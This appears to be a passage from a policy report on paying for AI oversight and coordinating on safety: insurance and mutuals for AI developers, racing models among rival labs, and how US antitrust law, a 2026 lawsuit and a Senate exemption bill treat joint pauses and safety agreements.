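Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular bill. Suppose an insurer charges 33 per unit without oversight and 3 with it. A firm that has to buy the insurance can then spend 10 on reviewers to cut its premium by 30, for a net saving of 20 that it sees every year. The insurer has to judge the quality of the reviewers' work, because a firm could otherwise earn the discount by hiring people who approve everything. It also has little accident data for setting prices. Without liability or a legal duty to insure, a firm has no reason to buy cover for harm to outsiders.

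One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and police each other through it. If five members split the cost of a 1 billion accident equally, each pays 200 million, so each has good reason to inspect the others. But a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them all, and the members could use the conditions for joining to exclude new competitors.

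### Agreements among rivals

If every firm agrees to pay for oversight and keeps its word, none needs market power to afford it, just as when a law requires all of them to pay. But each firm can save the cost of its reviewers by cheating, and a firm that keeps the agreement while others cheat has to pay out of its own rents. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two choose their own pace, the risk falls only 27 percent as much as when all three slow down.

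Fudenberg and Koh found that two racing firms can stop before disaster if each sees immediately when the other stops. If they find out too slowly, or if each thinks the other is likely never to stop, both may keep racing until disaster happens. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Firms in such an agreement need to know whether the others are complying, which is different from knowing how capable the others' systems are. In some versions of the 2013 model, knowing rivals' capabilities made the race more dangerous. An outside auditor could report whether each firm had complied without disclosing its capabilities.

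### How antitrust law treats safety agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat price-fixing and agreements to limit output as illegal per se, whatever the justification.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court might treat a joint pause in AI development as per se illegal. A lab that decides alone to pause runs little legal risk but achieves little. A formal agreement between labs carries the most risk. The arrangement is easier to defend if each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, though one lab's failed test could still stop another's work. The monitoring and penalties that make a pause effective also help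 prove that an agreement exists.

Safety may not be a valid defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might treat catastrophic AI risk more leniently, but a company that loses its case may owe three times the damage. Developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed a law that required all of them to stop at a certain level of capability.

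Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. In September 2026, four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from the companies' own statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers already discourage researchers from contacting other companies about security problems.

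Congress has protected some cooperation. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to research ventures and standard-setting that qualify under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked whether they should replace their withdrawn guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the Mercatus Center. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbors for AI safety work in any new guidelines.

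A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would go further. It would exempt companies that share information about serious AI risks or agree to delay training or releasing a model. Before delaying, they would have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI risks overall. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records the bill's introduction in the Senate on July 23, 2026, and lists no later action.

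The bill has weaknesses as a safeguard against collusion. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the public could not see the notices. The bill's explicit statement that the exemption doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up markets applies to information sharing but not to agreements to delay. A joint delay could also let the companies earn high margins on their existing models for longer, and that motive would be hard to distinguish from a real concern about safety.

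Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the companies' own request for a broad exemption as an attempt to dig a moat against competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that a standard-setting organization could work within existing law. Companies could use such an organization to agree on how to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. This would probably carry less legal risk than a joint pause, because each company could still choose when to release its products. However, it would not stop a company from employing too few reviewers.
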